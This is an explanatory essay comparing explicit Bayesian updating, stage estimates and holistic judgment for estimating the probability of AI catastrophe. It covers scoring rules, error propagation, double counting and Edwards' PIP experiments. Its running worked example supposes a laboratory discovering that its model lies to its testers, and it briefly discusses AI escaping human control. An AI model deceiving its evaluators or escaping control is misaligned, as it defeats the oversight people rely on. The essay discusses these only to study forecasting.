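# Explicit likelihood ratios versus holistic judgment in estimating the risk of AI catastrophe

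## Two ways to put a number on AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is a disaster caused by artificial intelligence on the scale of mass death, human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. None has happened, but many people who build or study AI estimate the probability of one, often called "p(doom)". Their estimates range from well under 1% to above 90%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of AI skeptics gave an existential catastrophe a probability of 0.1%, while a group of people worried about AI gave it 25%.

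Some of that spread comes from people answering different questions. Some use "doom" to mean literal extinction, as Axios points out, while others mean the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Their deadlines also differ. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A forecast for 2100 covers more than sixty additional years. An estimate means little unless the forecaster specifies the outcome and the deadline.

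People who agree on the question still give different answers, and they reach them in different ways. Many give a holistic estimate, a probability based on considering all the evidence together, with no stated calculation. Lohn describes experts who do this as weighing the evidence for and against in their heads and reporting the balance. Hinton told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

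Other forecasters calculate the probability. In explicit updating, the forecaster states a starting probability and then adjusts it by a stated amount for each piece of evidence. In a stage estimate, the forecaster lists the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, gives each one a probability assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies these probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI contains a well-known stage estimate. Explicit updating weighs evidence about whether an outcome will occur, while a stage estimate splits the outcome itself into parts. The two are easy to confuse because both involve multiplying a series of numbers.

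### Weighing evidence

Explicit updating uses Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability that is simplest when stated in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 10% is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or odds of 1 to 9. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Let H be the hypothesis that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, and let E be a new piece of evidence, such as a laboratory's discovery that its model lies to the people testing it. The prior is the probability of H before anyone counts E, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio, which some writers call the Bayes factor, is how many times more probable E is if H is true than if H is false. The rule is then:

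posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with the upright bar standing for "given":

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) defines the probability of H given E as P(H and E) divided by P(E). Dividing this by the same definition for not-H cancels P(E) and leaves P(H and E) divided by P(not-H and E). Each joint probability equals its hypothesis's prior multiplied by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, which gives the rule.

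A forecaster whose prior is 10% starts with odds of 1 to 9. If this forecaster thinks the discovery of the lying model is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, the odds become 3 to 9, which is a probability of 3/12, or 25%. A second forecaster who started at 1% and accepted the same likelihood ratio would move from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 3 to 99, or just under 3%. Although the two agree about the strength of the evidence, their final estimates differ by a factor of more than eight because their priors differed by a factor of ten.

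In some fields, researchers can calculate both parts of a likelihood ratio from counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of J. Doe, a randomly chosen American who was alive at the start of 2000. About 0.87% of Americans died that year. People aged 75 or over made up 57% of those who died and 5.6% of those who survived, a likelihood ratio of about ten. Learning that Doe was in this age group therefore multiplies the odds of death by about ten and raises the probability to about 8%. Doe still very probably survived the year, because the prior probability of death was so low.

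Doe's prior came from a reference class, meaning a set of past cases in which the frequency of an outcome (the base rate) serves as the starting probability. Americans alive in 2000 are an obvious reference class for Doe, but there is no obvious one for AI catastrophe. In the research that Lohn discusses, the worried group pointed to more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, and the skeptics pointed to how slowly sweeping changes tend to happen. Starting from the first set of cases gives a far higher prior than starting from the second.

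When more evidence arrives, the posterior becomes the new prior, and the forecaster multiplies it by the new likelihood ratio. Multiplying separately assessed likelihood ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether H was true would learn nothing about one piece from the other. Two news stories about the same experiment, for example, are not conditionally independent.

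### Splitting an outcome into steps

A stage estimate needs no new evidence at all. It uses the same definition of conditional probability, rearranged: the probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. For three steps,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

In an invented example, a forecaster gives an 80% chance that by 2100 somebody builds AI systems able to overpower human institutions, a 30% chance that such systems escape control if they exist, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if they do escape. The product is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 9.6%. The 40% has to be the chance of catastrophe in a world where powerful AI systems are already out of control. If the forecaster chooses that figure with today's world in mind, the multiplication no longer gives the right result.

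Each factor in a stage estimate is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so adding a step can never raise the product. Likelihood ratios can be above or below 1, so they can move an estimate in either direction. A stage estimate also covers only the route that its steps describe. Axios separates catastrophes in which people turn powerful AI into a weapon from those in which people lose control of it, and the steps above cover only loss of control. The forecaster would have to estimate the risk from weaponized AI separately and add it, counting only once any future in which both occur.

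A forecaster can also combine the two calculations. Suppose the discovery of the lying model bears only on the second step, and is three times as likely if powerful systems would escape control as if they would not. The forecaster's 30% for that step is odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying those odds by three gives 9 to 7, or about 56%, which raises the whole product from 9.6% to 18%. That increase corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about two for the catastrophe itself. Each likelihood ratio applies to one particular hypothesis, so a forecaster who applies the ratio for one step to the final outcome will overstate the evidence.

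### The judgment inside the calculation

The numbers in such calculations are themselves holistic estimates, made about smaller questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with different priors can agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts the evidence if they know the objective chance of the evidence when the hypothesis is true, if they know how often such evidence turns up in that case, or if the hypothesis logically implies the evidence. Scientists often design experiments so that one of these conditions holds. None holds for AI catastrophe. For example, there are no past AI catastrophes in which to count how often models lied to their testers beforehand. A forecaster who says "three times as likely" has thought over everything they know about AI and produced a figure without calculating it. The prior and the 30% in the stage estimate come from the same kind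 of judgment.

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes three ways to justify a risk estimate to a skeptic. Roughly, an inductive justification relies on the record of similar cases, a deductive one on a theory of how the phenomenon works, and a subjective one on personal judgment. Under this scheme, an estimate can be deductive in form, showing every multiplication, even if all its inputs are subjective.

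A survey can also mix the two methods by asking for holistic estimates within separate scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, which counted an event as a catastrophe if more than a tenth of the world's population died within five years. The median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Both figures are holistic judgments, but the pace of progress works like the first step of a stage estimate. A reader who thought the two scenarios were equally likely and the only possibilities could average the figures to get 6%.

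A holistic estimator makes one large judgment, while someone who calculates the risk makes several smaller ones and combines them with arithmetic that other people can check. Calculating improves accuracy only if people judge the smaller questions well enough to make up for the errors that build up when they multiply the answers. Whether they do needs to be tested.

Lohn objects to reporting risk as a single probability, however the forecaster arrives at it. If you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might estimate the chance of rolling a star as one in three. But you know only that between one and four of the six faces have a star. Lohn would have experts report three quantities that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it will not, and their ignorance. The probability is then the first divided by the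 sum of the first two. An expert who reports certainties of 0.25 and 0.75, with no ignorance, has a probability of 25%, and so does an expert who reports 0.001 and 0.003, with ignorance of 0.996. A policymaker would want to know which of the two gave the estimate. Lohn accepts that these quantities are no easier to elicit accurately than probabilities are. Ordinary probabilities also have the practical advantage of long-established scoring methods.

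### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance on Monday and a 30% chance on Tuesday, and it rains on both days. Monday's forecast scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and Tuesday's scores (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. The average is 0.265, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50% every time.

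Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score for the US Weather Bureau. The original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the figures above. On that scale, ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs, and squared error meets that requirement. On the modern scale, someone who believes that rain is 70% likely can expect to score 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming that rain is certain.

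Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for the other probabilities the forecaster uses. Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. The person who said 30% on all ten of Brier's occasions would have been perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not have distinguished the rainy occasions from the dry ones.

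Neither measure can settle who is right about a catastrophe by 2100. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them commit to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of everyone. If 2100 passes safely, a forecast of 0.1% would score almost zero and a forecast of 25% would score 0.0625, so the skeptic would win. But the skeptic gave a safe outcome a probability of 99.9% and the worried forecaster gave it 75%, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3, which would hardly change anyone's mind. Calibration can't be measured from this one question because it requires many forecasts with known outcomes.

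All the evidence on which method is more accurate is therefore indirect. It comes from questions that already have answers, and applying it to AI catastrophe assumes that skill on those questions carries over. Some of it comes from a 2022 tournament on existential risks, whose 169 participants included subject experts and superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall, which gives no reason to prefer either group's view of the long run. It is also unsettled whether forecasters who are accurate over a few years tend to be accurate over longer periods. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the link between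 short-run and medium-run accuracy among the things to examine as the tournament's questions about 2030 resolve.

Smaller disasters offer another kind of indirect evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which AI models forecast harms at many thresholds, such as 100,000 deaths, $220 billion in damage, or the death of a tenth of humanity. Harford sees an advantage in this because people can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger ones. That inference is uncertain, since a forecaster could be right about how often AI causes costly accidents and wrong about whether such an accident could become a global catastrophe.

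Forecasting results from other subjects may also not carry over to AI. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that nobody yet knows how much worse they do on other kinds. Alexander also reports that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by the end of the year. It did, which gave that forecast a Brier score of 0.90. A well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes miss that badly, because events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, but luck is a less likely explanation for repeated misses in the same direction.

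## What the mathematics guarantees and where errors enter

Suppose a forecaster gives AI catastrophe by 2100 a prior of 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. (Choosing a prior for something that has never happened is also a problem.) The forecaster then learns that a laboratory has discovered that its model lies to the people testing it, that a senior safety researcher has resigned, and that several hundred experts have signed a public warning. The forecaster judges the discovery three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 3, and gives the resignation and the warning ratios of 2 each. The product is 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, so the posterior odds are 12 to 19 and the probability is 12/31, or about 39%.

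The arithmetic guarantees that this 39% posterior is coherent, meaning consistent with its inputs. Anyone who accepts the prior and the three ratios has to accept it, whatever order the news arrived in. A forecaster who accepted the inputs but bet as if the risk were 20% could be led into a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

A coherent estimate can still rest on wrong inputs. A different prior with the same three ratios would give a different but equally coherent posterior. In *External Correspondence*, Yates treats consistency with the axioms of probability and correspondence with what eventually happens as separate standards for a forecaster. The Brier score measures correspondence. Bayes' theorem secures only consistency, which people can achieve without calculating anything because, as *the bayesian mindset* points out, the theorems in favor of coherence require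 people to act as if they had probabilities, not to write them down.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the researcher resigned and the experts signed their warning because of the lying model. Once someone knows about the lying, the resignation and the warning are no more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in any other world, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. Only the ratio of 3 for the lying changes the odds, which become 3 to 19, a probability of 14%. The forecaster who said 39% multiplied correctly but estimated each ratio without taking the other news into account.

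Bayes' theorem can handle overlapping evidence exactly, provided that the forecaster judges each ratio in the light of what has already been counted:

combined ratio = (ratio for E₁) × (ratio for E₂ given E₁) × (ratio for E₃ given E₁ and E₂)

If the researcher and the experts had some further reasons for alarm, the resignation might have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and the warning 1.2. The product would then be 5.4 and the probability 22%. Ratios like these are hard to judge because, in a list of twenty items, the ratio for the last item has to take the other nineteen into account.

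Tempering is a cruder remedy, in which the forecaster raises the product of the ratios to a power below 1. With an exponent of 0.5, the 12 becomes about 3.5 and the probability is 15%. That is close to right if all the new information comes from the lying model, but far too low if the three pieces are independent, in which case the right answer is 39%. The exponent has to match the amount of overlap, which the formula does not measure. An exponent of one third gives the geometric mean of the three ratios, about 2.3, and a probability of 11%, which is less than the discovery of the lying model would justify by itself.

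Owen Cotton-Barratt raised a related problem in a comment on *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), a GiveWell essay by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator. A technical supplement to the essay combined several models of the same question by taking a geometric mean. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that adding a slight variant of a model already on the list could change the answer considerably while adding almost no new information. He suggested tracking how far the models depend on one another, and Karnofsky agreed.

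Tempering can also correct ratios that are too strong. If a forecaster habitually reports a ratio of 4 for evidence worth 2, and 9 for evidence worth 3, an exponent of 0.5 corrects both. Someone must first discover the habit by comparing the forecaster's past ratios with outcomes. Researchers have tried tempering and removing duplicate evidence on AI forecasters, using questions with known answers, but there is no such record of ratios and outcomes for AI catastrophe.

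### How errors grow

Even without double counting, each ratio is a guess. A ratio twice its correct value is off by one doubling, and a ratio four times its correct value is off by two. When the forecaster multiplies the ratios, these errors add.

Suppose each ratio is typically off by a factor of 2, in either direction. If the errors are independent, some overstatements cancel some understatements, and the typical total for *n* ratios is √*n* doublings. If the errors are shared, none of them cancel and the total is *n* doublings. The typical error in the product is therefore

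- a factor of 2^√*n* if the errors are independent
- a factor of 2^*n* if the errors are shared.

For three ratios, these factors are about 3.3 for independent errors and 8 for shared ones. If the correct posterior is 39%, an independent error of typical size would move the forecaster's estimate to 16% or 68%, and a shared one would move it to 7% or 83%. For nine ratios, the factors are 8 and 512.

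Shared errors are likely when one person supplies all the ratios. A forecaster who underestimates how much bad news a safe world would produce will make the denominator of every ratio too small. The product will then be too high, and adding more evidence will increase the error.

The same reasoning shows when explicit updating has less random error than a holistic estimate. Let *s*₀ be the typical error in the prior odds, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ the typical errors in the ratios, and *s*_h the typical error in the odds that the same person would give holistically, all in doublings. Independent errors add as squares, so explicit updating has less random error if

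*s*₀² + *s*₁² + … + *s*ₙ² < *s*_h²

If every input is equally noisy, calculating has less random error than holistic judgment only when each input's error is smaller than *s*_h / √(*n* + 1). The example has four inputs, counting the prior, so each must be less than half as noisy as the holistic estimate. If all four are typically off by a factor of 2, the calculated odds are typically off by a factor of 4, and the holistic odds would have to be off by more than that for calculating to do better. An error of a factor of 4 in the odds would move an estimate of 39% down to 14% or up to 72%, and unaided judgment about AI catastrophe could plausibly be worse than this. But the condition is stricter if the errors are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of inputs, the calculated odds are typically off by a factor of 9.

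Decision analysts have derived similar conditions for probabilities built up from parts. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) expresses the random error of such an estimate in terms of the properties of its components and compares it with the error of a direct estimate. *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis* (Andradòttir and Bier, 1998) models estimates that average over several scenarios and shows how the choice of scenarios determines whether splitting is better than asking directly. *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation* (Mosleh and Bier, 1992) finds that both the number of parts and the way of recombining them can change the result significantly.

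*Introduction to Fermi estimates* (Sempere, 2022) gives a more optimistic argument. A Fermi estimate is a rough figure for an unknown quantity, made by multiplying guesses about its parts. Sempere assumes that the guesses are independent and centered on the right values. On a logarithmic scale, the value being estimated then grows in proportion to the number of guesses, *n*, while the error grows only with √*n*, so the error shrinks relative to the value. If people guess everything with about the same relative error on that scale, splitting a quantity into parts and multiplying the guesses should be more accurate than guessing it directly.

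The result depends mostly on that last assumption, which implies that a direct guess has *n* times the error of a guess about one part, so splitting is bound to reduce the error. The assumption also fails for evidence that points both ways. Ratios of 3 and 1/3 multiply to 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the assumption implies that people judge the combined force of such evidence with no error. Sempere defends the measure of relative error as independent of units, but this is true only for the quantities themselves. Switching from meters to centimeters adds a constant to every logarithm without changing the spread, so the ratio of the spread to the logarithm changes.

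A single bad input can throw off an estimate. Sempere estimated the membership of the Chinese Communist Party by multiplying a billion people by a guess of 0.5% to 3%, which gave 5 to 30 million. The true figure is nearly 100 million. Splitting an estimate into parts helps when people know the parts better than the whole. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* quotes a warning from the forecasting literature that decomposition can reduce accuracy when the parts are more complex or less familiar, or when the number of judgments tires people out. Few people have practice judging how often experts would sign warnings in a world where AI turns out safe.

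Bias further complicates the comparison because a bias in each ratio accumulates in full. The average squared error of an estimate is its random variance plus the square of its bias. Suppose the forecaster's ratios are too high by a factor of 1.5 on average. Over three ratios, that adds a bias of about 1.8 doublings to the random error of 2, and the typical error rises from a factor of 4 to a factor of about 6. With nine ratios, bias would account for nearly three quarters of the squared error. Averaging many forecasters' estimates reduces the random error but not any bias they share. Holistic estimates are biased too, and which method has the lower sum of variance and squared bias can't be worked out by algebra alone, so both have to be measured.

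### Evidence and hypotheses left out

A forecaster can judge every ratio correctly and still go wrong by counting only some of the evidence. Suppose a laboratory test has a 60% chance of catching a model lying if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it is not, a ratio of 3. A clean result then has probabilities of 40% and 80%, a ratio of one half, and should lower the forecaster's estimate from 5% to 2.6%. Clean results get less publicity, so forecasters can easily leave them out.

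The effect builds up quickly. In a world that is not heading for catastrophe, ten independent tests of this kind would on average produce two alarming results and eight clean ones. A forecaster who counted only the alarming results would multiply the odds by 9 and reach 32%. Counting all ten would bring the estimate down to about 0.2%. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone say in 2018 that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort. A skeptic who explains away every alarming result makes the same mistake in the other direction.

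Sometimes other people select the evidence. If a campaign group would have found three alarming stories to publish whether or not a catastrophe was coming, the fact that it published three has a likelihood ratio of 1, however alarming the stories are. The forecaster has to estimate how likely the group was to publish such stories in each case, which is different from how likely the events in them were.

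A forecaster can also leave out hypotheses. "No catastrophe" covers many different futures, and the denominator of a likelihood ratio is an average over all of them. Suppose the forecaster arrived at 20% by considering only futures in which AI is safe because models are honest. In other safe futures, models lie but people keep them under control, and the test would catch lying 60% of the time, just as it would before a catastrophe. If these futures make up half the probability of "no catastrophe", the average is 40% and the discovery's likelihood ratio is 1.5 instead of 3. With the other two ratios unchanged, the posterior falls from 39% to 24%.

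The omission also affects how evidence accumulates. The discovery makes futures with controlled liars more probable relative to those with honest models, so futures with controlled liars now account for three quarters of the probability of "no catastrophe". A second discovery of the same kind would therefore have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, even if the two tests were independent within each kind of future. Multiplying 1.5 by 1.5 would overstate the combined evidence.

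Listing all the alternatives can also bias the estimates. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* found that people shift their probabilities toward an equal split among the listed possibilities. A forecaster assigning probabilities to "catastrophe", "narrow escape" and "no serious harm" would tend to drift toward a third for each, and dividing "catastrophe" into two entries would tend to raise its total. Forecasters working from the same list would share this bias.

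### What you expect to believe later

Coherence also limits how people should expect their own estimates to change. Before the laboratory runs its test, the forecaster gives an alarming result a probability of 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 22%. Such a result would raise the estimate from 5% to 13.6%, and a clean one, with a probability of 78%, would lower it to 2.6%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two future estimates average exactly 5%. In general,

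P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

so a coherent forecaster's expected future belief equals the forecaster's present belief. One consequence is that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their probability will ever be *x* times as high. A forecaster at 5% can give at most an even chance to reaching 10%, and at most a 13% chance to reaching the 39% of the example.

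Carlsmith argues that gut estimates of AI risk break this rule. Take someone in 2023 who gave an 80% chance that GPT-6, then hypothetical, would be "scary smart". Suppose this person would put the chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 50% after seeing such a model, and at 10% otherwise. Their estimate in 2023 should then have been 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But a distant danger does not feel real, and their gut estimate was 10%. When a scary smart model arrives, their estimate jumps to 50%, even though they had thought it would probably arrive.

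Breaking the question into scenarios may not fix this. In another version of the example, the person considers the scenarios separately, but from a distance, and puts the risk at only 20% in a world with a scary-smart GPT-6. The overall estimate is then 18%, still less than half of what it should be. The arithmetic is correct, but the 20% conditional probability is a gut estimate with the same fault.

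Something similar happened to Carlsmith. His report on power-seeking AI gave a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Dividing the first by the second gives a risk of under 8% if the systems are built. He realized soon afterwards that he expected to be much more frightened than that figure warranted when facing them, and he more than doubled the 5%. He notes that by the rule he should have thought such a doubling less likely than not. The 5% was a stage estimate, so calculating it had not protected him from this inconsistency. But because he had also published the 65%, anyone could do the division and ask whether 8% was believable.

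The rule is easy to misapply. It constrains the average of a forecaster's future beliefs, but the forecaster can often still predict the direction of the next change. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill. The risk of death is therefore 8%. A sign a mile ahead will announce if there is no waterfall, so there is an 80% chance that the risk will soon rise to 10% and a 20% chance that it will fall to zero. Someone who thinks powerful AI is probably coming, and probably survivable, can likewise expect to become more worried for a while, but should not expect to become much more worried.

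Future gut feelings may also be untrustworthy. People who are afraid of flying know that their estimate of the risk of a crash will rise once they are on the plane, but they have no reason to raise it in advance. Carlsmith says that whether to trust the later self is a judgment call, and he tends to trust it because it will have seen more. He also warns against defending an old estimate for the sake of consistency. If the old estimate was simply wrong, it is best to say "oops" and change it.

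A single rise in someone's estimate therefore does not prove that they made an error, because surprising evidence might justify it. The limit is most restrictive for extreme estimates. An estimate of one in five million, which Carlsmith attributes to the philosopher David Thorstad, allows at most a 0.01% chance of ever reaching 0.2%. At the other end, someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe must be at least 99% sure that no evidence will ever lower their estimate to 99%.

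Explicit updating makes these checks easier, since the forecaster can ask beforehand how each result would change the estimate. It may also help when a forecaster's view shifts from day to day, as Carlsmith reports of himself and others. On some days he cannot see how AI could go well, and on others the argument for disaster seems oddly specific. Grace suggests this happens because people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. A written list keeps the same evidence in view each day, although the forecaster might still assign it different ratios.

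### The case for judging the whole

Karnofsky's GiveWell essay defends what he calls cluster thinking, which is close to holistic judgment. A cluster thinker looks at a question from several perspectives, such as a detailed model, expert opinion and the record of similar cases, and limits the influence of each according to how robust it seems. In the alternative, sequence thinking, a person builds one model of the question, puts a best guess into each part and accepts the result. Karnofsky notes that cluster thinkers can use calculations too, so the contrast is not between calculation and intuition. He also claims that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, which is different from claiming that it leads to more accurate beliefs.

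One of his arguments is that a single missing or badly estimated number can ruin a long calculation. The economist Robin Hanson argued for signing up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, using ten propositions that he thought were each 50% to 80% likely. If one of them should have had a probability of 1 in 100,000, the conclusion would be completely wrong. Explicit updating has the same weakness. If the forecaster in the example had assigned the lying model a likelihood ratio of 300 instead of 3, the posterior would have been 98%.

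A rule that no single ratio may exceed 10 would hold that estimate down to 68%. If 300 were correct, the rule would discard the forecaster's most important evidence. Such limits help if people who report enormous ratios are usually mistaken. Karnofsky thinks they usually are, and adds that people correct their errors with the same faulty judgment that produced them. He compares the position to that of a drunk person who has just worked out an excellent reason to jump from a height. The sensible course is to distrust the whole line of reasoning rather than discount it further.

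Robert Wiblin, commenting on the essay, objected that cluster thinking can ignore enormous differences in scale. If astronomers found that the universe was 10²² times larger than anyone had thought, a cluster thinker might rank a charity promoting space colonization the same as before. This objection is about how much an outcome matters, and an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe does not depend on how bad the catastrophe would be. Wiblin guessed that cluster thinking improves accuracy on yes-or-no predictions, but worried that it would fail mostly in the cases with the highest stakes.

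Rationalization is a more serious problem for holistic estimates. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, commented that someone with ten arguments for a view can lose one without becoming less confident, because nine remain. In an explicit calculation, losing an argument changes the estimate by a definite amount. If the laboratory's discovery turns out to be a mistake, removing its ratio of 3 lowers the estimate from 39% to 17%. Karnofsky accepted that rationalization is a danger and that sequence thinking is more transparent. But he doubted that it relies any less on intuition, since people have to guess many of the most important numbers and can often reach whatever conclusion they like.

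Karnofsky also argued that successful forecasting systems tend to combine several models without letting any one dominate. That is as much a reason to distrust a lone gut feeling as a lone calculation, and a forecaster could treat both as inputs. Cotton-Barratt added that when two confident models disagree radically, one of them is probably badly wrong, and the truth is unlikely to lie halfway between them. The forecaster should then look for the mistake.

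Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of Bayesian reasoning and of concern about AI, argues in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* that a fielder trying to catch a ball should not calculate a probability distribution over landing places, because the brain has better methods built in. He thinks the laws of probability still govern the problem, but people often cannot do the computation required. He advises that "Numbers should come from numbers". In his view, putting invented figures through Bayes' theorem makes people feel more Bayesian than they are, and being accurate is more important than being consistent.

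Yudkowsky's main example is a talk about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the world. The speaker gave at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety analysis was wrong, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction if it was. Yudkowsky accepted that the analysis might be wrong but objected to using the numbers to give the argument authority. He suspected that the speaker would have offered the same figures however many safety papers physicists had published. If so, the figures did not depend on the evidence, which would be an error in explicit updating too.

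Yudkowsky's advice counts against holistic estimates of AI catastrophe at least as much as against calculated ones, because an intuitive estimate of 25% is also a number from a non-numerical procedure. People who followed the advice strictly would say "maybe" or "probably" instead of giving a figure, as Yudkowsky says he generally does in his own writing. For anyone who has to give a figure, he allows that translating feelings into probabilities can expose inconsistencies and errors such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone.

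The comparison with catching a ball is also limited. Fielders are good at catching because they have tried thousands of times and seen each result within seconds. Nobody has had that kind of practice estimating the risk of AI catastrophe, so there is little reason to expect the brain's built-in methods to be reliable there. The people who supply the numbers for an explicit calculation lack this practice too.

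## How well people weigh evidence, with and without a formula

Researchers can check how well people weigh evidence by setting problems for which Bayes' theorem gives the right answer. Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, did this in the 1960s for the US Air Force, which had to judge from many inconclusive reports whether an enemy was about to attack. The Air Force's problem is closer to estimating the risk of AI catastrophe than most laboratory tasks are, because there was no record of past nuclear wars to show how often each kind of report came first.

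### Revising too little

In the standard task, a researcher fills some bags with 600 blue and 400 red poker chips and others with 400 blue and 600 red. The researcher picks a bag at random and draws chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. After each draw, the participant states the probability that the bag is mostly blue. A blue chip is 1.5 times as likely to come from a mostly blue bag as from a mostly red one, so its likelihood ratio is 1.5. A red chip cancels a blue one. If four more blue chips than red have appeared, the odds that the bag is mostly blue are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, a probability of about 84%.

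Participants usually adjusted their estimates in the right direction but not far enough. When blue chips outnumbered red ones by 25, which justifies a probability above 99.99%, they gave answers of 80% to 90%. An answer of 85% amounts to giving each chip a likelihood ratio of about 1.07 instead of 1.5. Edwards called this conservatism. In *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (1965), he found it in several other tasks, including one with four hypotheses and twelve possible observations, in which a display gave participants every probability they needed. The exception was almost worthless evidence, which people treated as stronger than it was.

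Edwards concluded that people should judge each piece of evidence and leave the arithmetic to a machine. In his probabilistic information processing system, or PIP, an expert states how many times more likely each new report is under one hypothesis than under another, and a computer multiplies the ratios. This is explicit updating, but the expert never has to say how probable war is.

Edwards (1966) describes the first large test in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*. He and his colleagues invented a simplified world of 1975 and spent about ten hours teaching it to students. The 34 who completed the experiment worked through 18 scenarios, each made up of 60 reports from radar, spies and satellites. A typical report was an estimate that Soviet paratroop units had grown by about 20% in eight months. After each report, the students compared each of five possible wars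 with continued peace, starting from odds of 5 to 1 in favor of peace.

Only the PIP group stated likelihood ratios for a computer to multiply. The other three groups combined the reports in their heads. The table gives the odds of war to peace that those three groups typically reached on evidence that put the PIP group's odds at 99 to 1 for war or 99 to 1 for peace.

| What participants stated after each report | Who combined the reports | Evidence taking PIP to 99:1 for war | Evidence taking PIP to 99:1 for peace |
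|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratios (PIP) | Computer | 99:1 | 1:99 |
| Odds of war | Participant | 4.0:1 | 1:11.9 |
| Probability of war | Participant | 4.6:1 | 1:7.7 |
| Fair price of insurance against war | Participant | 1.9:1 | 1:6.6 |

The insurance group was the closest Edwards could get to existing practice, in which a commander looks at the reports and decides what to do. The journal version, *Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968), puts the next best system at 4.5 to 1. The groups mostly agreed about which wars the evidence favored, but differed in how much it changed their estimates.

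The gap comes from small differences in how people treated each report. Moving from odds of 5 to 1 for peace to 99 to 1 for war takes a combined likelihood ratio of 495, and moving to 4 to 1 for war takes 20. Spread evenly over 60 reports, these ratios average 1.11 and 1.05 per report. Most reports had almost no effect in any group. Out of 5,400 judgments, the average PIP participant gave about 105 ratios stronger than 2, while participants in the other groups changed their odds by that much only 10 to 16 times.

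These results don't show which group was right, because the experimenters wrote the reports themselves and there was no correct probability to compare with the answers. Edwards argued that when several systems agree on a conclusion, the best is the one that reaches it on the least evidence. But by that standard, a group that exaggerated every ratio would also look efficient. PIP also leaned further toward peace than the other groups, and Edwards accepted that he could not tell which of them was biased.

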